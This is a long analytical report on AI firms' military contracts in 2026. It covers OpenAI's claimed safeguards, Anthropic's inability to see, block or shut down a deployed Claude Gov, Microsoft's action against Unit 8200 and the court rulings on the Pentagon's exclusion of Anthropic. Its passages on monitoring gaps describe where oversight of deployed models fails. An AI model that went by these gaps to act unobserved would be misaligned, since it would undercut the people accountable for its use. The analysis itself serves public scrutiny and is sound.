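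OpenAI's account is probably right, because it is specific and the company would be badly embarrassed if the promised document contradicted it. But OpenAI and the Pentagon both had reasons to disown the clause, and the public still has only their statements as evidence.

The contract of 27 February cannot currently settle the matter because officials redacted the text of its section on testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models". They had left the passage under the same heading readable in the document they now call a draft.

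The number on a modification doesn't prove which text the parties signed, because every draft of P00003 can carry the same number. The signatures of 6 February prove that OpenAI agreed to some version, but they are on a separate document. Proving which version is final would require the signed page, the exact text it refers to, and any later modification that changed the clause. The Pentagon could release them, or the judge could require an official to explain under oath which version is final.

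If officials released one draft as a final contract by mistake, other documents in the release could also be drafts. The information-sharing provision is fairly safe to rely on because it appears in all four companies' agreements. The clause on placing engineers with military units is less certain because it comes from a single OpenAI document, although neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon is reported to have disputed it.

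## Whether anyone can check that the terms are kept

Even a complete, signed contract records only what the military promised. Suppose a command's terms forbid domestic surveillance, but an analyst there uses the model to search a year of location records from 200,000 phones in an American city. Can the company that made the model see or stop the search? What can it do if it finds out a month later?

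A company may be able to do one of these things and not the others. In 2025 Microsoft would not look at the files an Israeli military unit kept on its servers, but it did cut off the unit's access. Anthropic can neither see what the Pentagon asks its military models nor switch them off.

### What Anthropic can see of Claude Gov

The best evidence on Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, comes from the order that the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026. Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training the model to behave as intended, running safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and making users accept a usage policy. The safeguards on Claude Gov are much more limited. A monitoring tool records a risk score for prompts, but it can't block a request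 or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic can't read the scores.

The court called the Pentagon's version of the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means or directly see how the military uses the model. Once the company hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change how Claude Gov behaves, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before allowing its use. Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests.

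The analyst's search might therefore get a high risk score that nobody at Anthropic sees. Someone at the Pentagon or one of its contractors can presumably read the scores, but the court did not identify anyone responsible for reading them.

These facts come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had a reason to stress how little access it had, because the Pentagon had justified designating it a supply chain risk partly by warning that it could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the government controls the systems and had strong reason to contradict Ramasamy, and it did not, which makes these facts unusually well supported for a classified system. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, repeated the warning in a declaration of 17 March but dropped it from his next one, a week later.

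The order also corrects what unnamed sources had told reporters in February. One said that Anthropic could see both classified and unclassified use and was confident that all of it complied with the company's policy (Fox News, *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*, 2026). Another doubted that Anthropic could see enough to be comfortable with every use (Axios, *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). By April, Anthropic was telling a federal appeals court that it had no visibility and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed a model (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026).

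The February claim may have been partly true, since the court found only that Anthropic could not see usage directly. Palantir, which supplied Claude to the military, could have told Anthropic how its customers were using the model, and Anthropic said at the time that it worked closely with partners on compliance. This would still be a weak check, because a partner that reports a breach risks its own military business.

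### OpenAI's account of its safeguards

In its February post on the Pentagon agreement, OpenAI wrote that its set-up would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines. The set-up relies on a "safety stack", meaning the technical safeguards around the model, and on staff with security clearances.

Outsiders have confirmed little of this. The main independent evidence is the contract document of 27 February that The Intercept obtained.

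| Safeguard | What OpenAI says it is for | What outsiders have confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model only in the cloud | Keeps it off "edge" devices, where it might power an autonomous weapon | Nothing beyond statements by OpenAI and its chief executive |
| Classifiers, programs that screen use of the model, which OpenAI runs and updates | Help verify that nobody crosses a red line | Nothing; a section headed "System Oversight" may cover them, but officials blacked it out |
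| Cleared engineers working with the government | Help the government use the system, and give "additional assurance" | The document provides for engineers to work with military units |
| Cleared safety researchers | Help improve the safeguards over time | Nothing |

The engineers' presence is the only safeguard with outside support, but it is also the least like an inspection, because they are there to help government staff use the system. The readable text neither requires them to look for improper searches nor gives them a right to report one to OpenAI.

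If the classifiers work as OpenAI describes, the company has a much better chance than Anthropic of catching the analyst. A classifier could flag a request to list the phones that were at a mosque on Fridays, and a cleared employee could ask the command about it. OpenAI would still depend on the command for context, such as why the command bought the records and what its lawyers had approved.

OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might alter its model's behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced that it would keep full discretion over its safeguards and update its classifiers on the Pentagon's classified system. If those classifiers can block a request, OpenAI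 has a power that the Pentagon considered dangerous for Anthropic to have. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI more, since Michael's memorandum also complained at length about Anthropic's hostility. Or the classifiers may only record and flag requests, in which case OpenAI could detect a forbidden use but not prevent it.

OpenAI also promised that it would not give the Pentagon models with their "guardrails off". A little over a week earlier, Axios had reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for military users on unclassified systems. Both statements can be true, because the promise concerned the classified agreement, but a reader of the post could easily have thought it covered all the company's military work.

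It is also unclear when any of these safeguards began operating. The Pentagon announced its agreements with eight companies in May but did not say when their models would be available on classified networks, Breaking Defense noted.

Neither Google nor xAI has published an account of its safeguards as detailed as OpenAI's.

### Venezuela and Iran

In January 2026 US special operations forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in a raid that included bombing sites in Caracas. The Wall Street Journal reported on 13 February that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). Two sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the raid as well as in preparing for it, but Axios could not establish what the model did (*Pentagon's use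 of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). The military had previously used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence. Anthropic would not comment on any specific operation.

Fox News pointed out that Anthropic's guidelines prohibit using Claude for violence, weapons development or surveillance, which was a fair reading of the policy for ordinary customers. But Anthropic had said since 2024 that it could loosen the rules for selected agencies by contract, and it had not published the Pentagon's terms. So even with a full account of the raid, a reader in February could not have known whether the military had broken those terms.

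More is known about Iran. The United States began its strikes there on 28 February, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The order gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and CBS News reported in March that the military was still using them in Iran. Quartz, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the military used them for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, declined to discuss specific systems.

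Central Command uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, in which Claude and other AI tools propose targets, rank them and help match weapons to them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and reportedly 13,000 by 6 April. Many officers can review targets at the same time, so these figures don't show how long anyone spent on each. Checking this many decisions afterwards would be a lot of work for an outsider.

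On the first day of the campaign, a missile struck an elementary school in Minab, killing at least 120 children. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that it was probably an American-made Tomahawk. The Pentagon did not publicly accept responsibility, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised a thorough investigation.

In June, Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about Claude's role in the strike. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he said. He also said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because he thought the principle that "a human makes the final decision" had been followed.

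The Next Web objected that Amodei could not know whether anyone had obeyed the principle if he did not know how the military had used the model. The objection is right about the strike. Amodei may have known that Maven is designed to require a person's approval, which would be some evidence of compliance, but the design does not show what users did that day. Nobody has publicly shown whether Claude contributed to the strike.

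Anthropic's rule is also easier to satisfy than it sounds. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, warned that faster targeting could reduce human decisions to a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, worried that having Claude in the system would dilute human judgement. Checking whether officers really weighed each target would require records of what they saw and how long they spent on it. The Pentagon, whose conduct is in question, is best placed to hold those records.

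### Termination, and why a supplier may hesitate

If a company learns of a breach, its main remedy is to terminate the contract. OpenAI says it could do this if the government violated the terms, but that it doesn't expect to need to. Termination can end the customer's right to use the model in future, but it can't undo a search or strike that has already happened.

Ending the contract may not stop the model from running. Anthropic cannot shut down a deployed copy of Claude Gov, so it would have to rely on the Pentagon or its contractors to remove the copy, or ask a court to order them to. Anthropic could withhold the next version, but the old one would keep working. OpenAI has not explained whether it could switch off its service on the classified networks without the Pentagon's help.

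A supplier also has to know enough to accuse its customer of breaking the terms, and the customer can hold its questions against it. After the Venezuela raid, a senior official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military used Claude in it, and that the question "caused real concerns" at the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having discussed specific operations with the department. In the memorandum justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic's leadership questioned a use of its technology during active operations.

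The US District Court for the Northern District of California traced this complaint to a remark an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. The court's order does not name the operation. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it. Other suppliers can conclude that even a question to a partner may end up in a file on their loyalty.

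The financial risk goes well beyond the contract. Anthropic faced the government's measures for refusing new terms. It estimated that if the measures came back into force, its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon would fall by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. A company that publicly accused the Pentagon of breaking existing terms could expect at least as much anger.

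A supplier may also be unable to leave when it wants to. In February, Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions.

A company's threat to leave would also put less pressure on the military than at the start of 2026. In February Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, and a senior official admitted that replacing it would be massively disruptive, according to Axios. Michael later told reporters it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", as Breaking Defense reported, and the Pentagon signed up several suppliers. If one of them now ended its contract over a breach, the military could move the work to another, perhaps one with looser terms.

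### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

The clearest public case of a company enforcing its terms against a military began on 6 August 2025, when the Guardian published an investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call into Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), the investigation found that the unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store and process vast numbers of intercepted phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

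Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company announced a review on 15 August, and its president, Brad Smith, told employees the result on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*.

Microsoft's reviewers read the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the unit's files. Smith wrote that Microsoft does not access customers' content in this kind of investigation, out of respect for their privacy. The reviewers found evidence about the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

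Smith concluded that this evidence "supports elements of The Guardian's reporting". Associated Press' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) went further, reporting that the review had determined that the ministry was using Microsoft's products to help carry out mass surveillance. The difference matters because a storage bill shows how much data a customer keeps, but not whose phone calls the data contains. The public case about the contents rested mainly on the journalists' sources. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that some of its sources were outside Microsoft and had information that the company could not access.

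Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services. It did not end its business with Israel, and Smith told staff that its cybersecurity work there would continue. On 10 October, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and other groups published a letter asking the company to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies.

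Microsoft acted fifty days after the Guardian's story, which was probably too late to affect the recordings. According to a later Guardian report, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Microsoft's decision still denied the unit some AI tools and imposed the burden of a move, but there is no evidence that it ended the surveillance.

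Even this partial success depended on conditions that mostly don't exist on a classified American network. Microsoft ran the service itself, so it could search its billing records and disable an account. Anthropic hands its model over and can't turn it off. Journalists also found people willing to describe what the unit was storing, but a source who described a search on a classified network would risk prosecution.

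Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions. If the unit stored the recordings there under the Project Nimbus contract, Amazon may be unable to suspend the unit's access, as Microsoft did, because the contract reportedly forbids suspending Israel's access even for a breach.

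## Anthropic's refusal and the two court rulings on it

Anthropic's break with the Pentagon began when the company refused to sign a new contract term. Neither side had yet accused the other of breaching their existing agreement. Outsiders know more about this negotiation than about any other over military AI because the government had to give a court the administrative record. That record includes three months of emails between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary.

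Two courts have reached opposite results on these events. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a different law.

### The negotiations

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Judge Rita Lin's order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language about those two bans from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026.

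Amodei based his argument mostly on what Claude could and could not do. He said Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended if it was used for surveillance, and that Anthropic did not think it was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On 15 January he wrote that the company's proposals came from knowing its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. He offered several times to help the Pentagon remove Claude if it decided Anthropic was the wrong supplier.

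Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of "all lawful use cases". He later said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" if it wanted an exception to a red line. In his 2 March memorandum, he described this as Anthropic claiming "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that the company had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy.

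Both descriptions could refer to the same offer. Anthropic may have thought that exceptions made its bans more flexible, while a commander would have seen them as a requirement to phone a company during an operation and wait for an answer.

The argument became public while Michael and Amodei were still trading drafts. In January Amodei published an essay that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and on 12 February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. News reports quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, both men complained about the "noise", and Amodei objected to comments by senior officials. Nobody in the government had yet recorded any concern that Anthropic was a supply chain risk.

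### The ultimatum and the refusal

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. The court's account of the meeting comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure or open to tampering.

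Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to treat Anthropic as essential to national security and make it supply Claude without restrictions.

Lin thought the threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. If the government was worried that Anthropic might withdraw its product, it could reasonably answer that an unreliable supplier is most dangerous when the military depends on that supplier. But this answer fits poorly with the fear of sabotage that the Pentagon later described, because an official who expects a company to tamper with its software would be unlikely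 to force the company to keep supplying it.

On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" do so. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he argued that AI could undermine democratic values in "a narrow set of cases", and that some uses were beyond what the technology could do safely.

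### The government's measures, 27 February to 6 March

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

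A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would bar a shipping company that carried military cargo from using Claude to answer its civilian customers' emails. Hegseth also accused Anthropic of "corporate virtue-signaling" and said the decision was final.

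Civilian agencies that had not been negotiating over autonomous weapons acted within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. An internal State Department instruction was to cancel "everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury followed on Monday.

The Pentagon wrote its justification afterwards, in a four-page memorandum by Michael dated 2 March, the next working day. Michael described a risk that had grown during the negotiations, first because Anthropic insisted on terms that constrained the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law", and then because it claimed the approval role. He also accused the company of using the talks for its own public relations, growing hostile through the press and questioning a use of Claude during active operations. Hegseth signed the formal determination on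 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March.

On the morning of 4 March, Michael also emailed Amodei updated contract language. He wrote that he had discussed Anthropic's latest draft with the department's lawyers, and added, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier he had called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. The email is strong evidence that he did not expect sabotage. It is weaker evidence that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its speech, because he may have thought a signed contract would solve the problem.

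In an article dated 4 March, The Information published a memo that Amodei had sent to staff on 27 February. He called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater" and wrote that the administration disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump and for backing AI regulation. The government later cited the memo in court, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the article is dated the day after Hegseth signed and nothing in the record suggests that officials had seen the memo before then.

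Finally, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts. Lin dated this order 5 March, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates it 6 March.

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and section 4713 of title 41. Congress passed section 3252 in 2011, after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to break into classified Pentagon networks, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Section 3252 lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive national security systems, including as a subcontractor. It does not let him exclude the supplier from other agencies or stop defence contractors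 from dealing with the supplier on unrelated work.

Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It also allows an agency to exclude a supplier, but Congress defined the risk more broadly.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "manipulate" its design or operation |
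| Court that ruled on Anthropic's challenge | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Judge Lin ruled the designation unlawful on 27 August 2026 | The court upheld the exclusion on 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic had to go to two courts because Congress allows only the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit to hear challenges under the 2018 Act. A company has 60 days from the notice to file there, according to Lawfare. Anthropic filed there on 9 March and sued in California the same day over the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity.

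On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its own systems while Lin's order protected Anthropic's other business.

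### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin ruled on 27 August without a trial, because the government had not contested the main facts. She first considered Anthropic's claim that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the measures.

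The government replied that statements connected with a contract negotiation were not protected speech. Lin rejected this, citing a Supreme Court decision that bargaining between a state and its employees' union can raise matters of great public concern. Anthropic had been arguing about limits on the government's use of AI, which mattered to people outside the negotiation.

Lin inferred the government's motive mainly from its own words. Hegseth and Trump had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance", rhetoric and ideology when they announced the measures. In his memorandum, Michael complained repeatedly about the company's statements to the press. The private emails had stayed respectful, so Lin took the accusation that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the military to mean public pressure.

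The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same to a company that refused without publicizing it. This was harder to prove because the government had argued in its own filings that Anthropic might secretly change its model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, signing would not have spared Anthropic the measures, so its refusal to sign could not fully explain them. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years and had given the company a top secret clearance during that time.

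Courts apply a more lenient First Amendment test when the government reacts to speech as an employer or a customer. Lin did not apply that test, because Trump and Hegseth had gone far beyond ending a contract, but she held that the measures would have failed it anyway. At the hearing, she had asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not give a yes or no answer.

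Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by damaging its reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work without first giving it notice and a hearing. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had ruled that the government owed advance notice to Hesai, which the government had labelled a "Chinese military company", and Lin saw no reason to give Anthropic less. Notice would also have let Anthropic explain that it could not switch off or alter a model the Pentagon had already deployed.

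Lin held that Congress had aimed section 3252 at hidden attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin thought that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms, and that if it did, the law would set no real limit on the secretary.

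The Pentagon had skipped required steps as well. The law required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the identical letters he sent to six committees did not explain this. The department's rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic. Michael argued that a reorganisation had given his office this job, but the department had not changed the rule.

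The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" and asked Lin to assume that he had not meant it. She refused because he had addressed the ban to every contractor, effective immediately, and law firms had begun advising clients to reconsider their ties to Anthropic. She also held that the Pentagon and eight other agencies had acted unlawfully in cutting off Anthropic's products.

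Anthropic lost one claim outright. It had argued that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products, and that the order therefore violated the separation of powers. Lin found that the company had mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing, and that exceeding a statute is not in itself a constitutional violation. The loss had little practical effect because she found other grounds for stopping the agencies from carrying out the order.

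Lin accepted throughout that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but she objected to the penalties the government had added. Her temporary order in March did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the August ruling let the government end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, criticised the ruling the next day in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He agreed that the words "national security" should not end judicial review, but he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". This is a good argument for replacing Anthropic, which Lin allowed, but it does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude.

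The government told Lin that its ordinary purchasing powers did not adequately reach contractors that build Claude into products they sell to the Pentagon. She answered that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memorandum and that existing rules already restrict subcontractors the government has suspended or barred. The D.C. Circuit took the problem more seriously than Lin did.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

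The two courts framed the dispute differently from the start. Lin wrote in her introduction of a desire to make "a public example" of Anthropic. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon excluded Claude after Anthropic "refused to relax contractual prohibitions" on its use. Judge Neomi Rao joined his opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

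The majority's main holding concerned the word "manipulate". Bot Mutiny recounts that the judges read the 2018 Act to cover the risk that anyone might manipulate a product to deny the customer its function, whatever the motive. They accepted that Anthropic had good intentions in shaping Claude's behaviour, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic pointed out that it had no back door or "kill switch". The majority answered that the Pentagon could not rely on systems "trapped in amber" and would eventually need a newer Claude, whose behavior Anthropic would shape through training.

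This is the majority's strongest point, because a military that can only keep an ageing model still depends on its supplier. But the same point applies to every AI developer, including OpenAI, which says it controls its own safeguards. The law would then largely let the secretary decide which suppliers to treat as a risk.

The judges had raised this concern about unpredictability at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried Claude "might not work in ways the government wants" and that Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks describe large language models in general. Anthropic differed from the Pentagon's other suppliers in that it had refused the new term.

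Like section 3252, the 2018 Act required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures. The majority accepted that he could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude, which would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty. For example, a contractor might use Claude both to draft routine reports and to sort intelligence, and the Pentagon would have to distinguish between the two uses.

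The majority held that any mistake in notifying Anthropic was harmless because the company later had a chance to object and failed. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting papers on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider. This reasoning seems weak, because Hegseth had already told the public that his decision was final. His refusal in June does not prove that he would have ignored the same objections in February, before he had committed himself. The majority also rejected the due process claim, holding that the need to act quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic after excluding it.

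The court also rejected the retaliation claim. The judges agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. In their view, the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential.

Michael's memorandum blamed both Anthropic's terms and its behaviour in the press, so it offers some support for both courts. The D.C. Circuit's explanation is plausible for the decision to remove Claude from military systems, because the Pentagon had demanded the term for months and Hegseth had tied the threat to a deadline for accepting it. The explanation is much less convincing for the measures Lin reviewed. A dispute over a military contract does not explain why the personnel office had to block Claude. The government also weakened this explanation by arguing in California that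 signing would not have removed the risk.

Henderson would have read the 2018 Act more narrowly. She noted that "manipulate" appears in a list with words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Judges often read a general word in light of the specific words around it, and she concluded that "manipulate" covered only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or face the same designation.

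The statute's text partly supports each side. Congress wrote "maliciously" before one item in the list but not before "manipulate", which suggests that manipulation need not be malicious. It also used "any person" where the older law had "an adversary". But suppliers so commonly control their own products that Congress would probably have mentioned such control if it had wanted to treat it as a security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points and argued that Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

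The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. So the two rulings do not formally conflict on that law, though the judges disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted.

### What the rulings mean for a supplier that refuses a term

A supplier's position depends on which law the Pentagon uses.

| What the supplier does | Under Judge Lin's ruling | Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling |
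|---|---|---|
| Refuses a term in private | The Pentagon may buy elsewhere, but may not treat the refusal alone as a supply chain risk under section 3252 | The Pentagon may exclude the supplier under the 2018 Act if the supplier could alter how its product works, even for good reasons |
| Refuses and explains why in public | The same, and the government may not add penalties because of what the supplier said | The speech is protected, but the supplier loses if the refusal was the real reason for the exclusion |

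The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more for future disputes than Lin's, because every challenge to an exclusion under the 2018 Act goes to that court, while other judges do not have to follow Lin. A secretary who wants to exclude an uncooperative supplier can now use the 2018 Act, which is broader than section 3252, and avoid most of the limits Lin found in that section. The ruling does not revive Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity, which never had a legal basis.

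Officials can also learn from Lin's ruling how to avoid a finding of retaliation. If Hegseth had written only that Anthropic had refused an essential term, the company would have had much less evidence that he was punishing its speech. A future secretary could exclude a supplier for the same reasons without insulting it.

Anthropic gained allies by going public. Fifteen groups of outsiders filed briefs supporting it in the D.C. Circuit, including former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. Thayer filed the only brief supporting the government. But Anthropic lost there, and the Pentagon added the publicity to its complaints in the memorandum. A supplier that refuses quietly would avoid that complaint, but it would have no claim of retaliation for speech if the Pentagon excluded it anyway.

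Signing a contract that allows "any lawful use" might not fully protect a supplier either. If the company then trained its next model to refuse certain targeting requests, that training could itself count as manipulation under the majority's reading. The Pentagon would be unlikely to act against a company it gets on with, but the company would be relying on goodwill as much as on its contract.

### The appeals

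On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also objected that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required. The Pentagon would not comment on the litigation.

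By 20 November, the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings favourable to the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but the other judges could draw on Henderson's dissent to argue for rehearing this one. The exclusion stays in force until a court rules otherwise.

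The government's appeal in the California case has moved even less. On 2 April it asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, to overturn Lin's temporary order, but it did not seek an emergency suspension. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled, and it was still paused when Lin issued her final decision in August. The D.C. Circuit ruled in September, but it may rehear the case, so both sides still have a reason to wait. Lin's final decision has also replaced the temporary order, so the government would normally need to appeal against the final decision to undo her findings.

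### Replacing Claude

By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight new suppliers, but the 180 days for removing Anthropic's products did not run out until the start of September. In her order a few days before that deadline, Lin still referred to the version of Anthropic's tools "currently in use". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the March notice. However, the government had argued before Lin that nobody had terminated Anthropic's federal contracts yet, and its own account in court is the better evidence. Lin said her temporary order was the reason they had not been terminated.

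The dispute also hurt contractors. Trade associations told the court that members' contracts had been ended and partnerships frozen, and that some members would have to re-engineer products containing Claude to keep their military work. One partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year moved a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which had no part in the dispute, to a competitor's model.

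The government also kept seeking Anthropic's help. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity work. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. Lin cited news reports from around then that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Mythos. She thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The government could argue that letting a distrusted supplier's model look for software flaws is safer than letting it help choose targets, but it gave her no evidence to explain the difference.

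The Pentagon agreement was worth far less to Anthropic than the billions in revenue the company feared losing under the full set of measures. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue had still grown in the spring, but Lin gave them little weight because her temporary order was protecting the company by then. The reports show that Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon and keep growing while a court held back most of the penalties, but not what would have happened without that protection.

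Anthropic refused to give up its two bans, but its refusal did not preserve them as limits on the military. The Pentagon is moving work from Claude to the other suppliers' models, under contracts that permit lawful use in general, with whatever narrower restrictions each supplier obtained.

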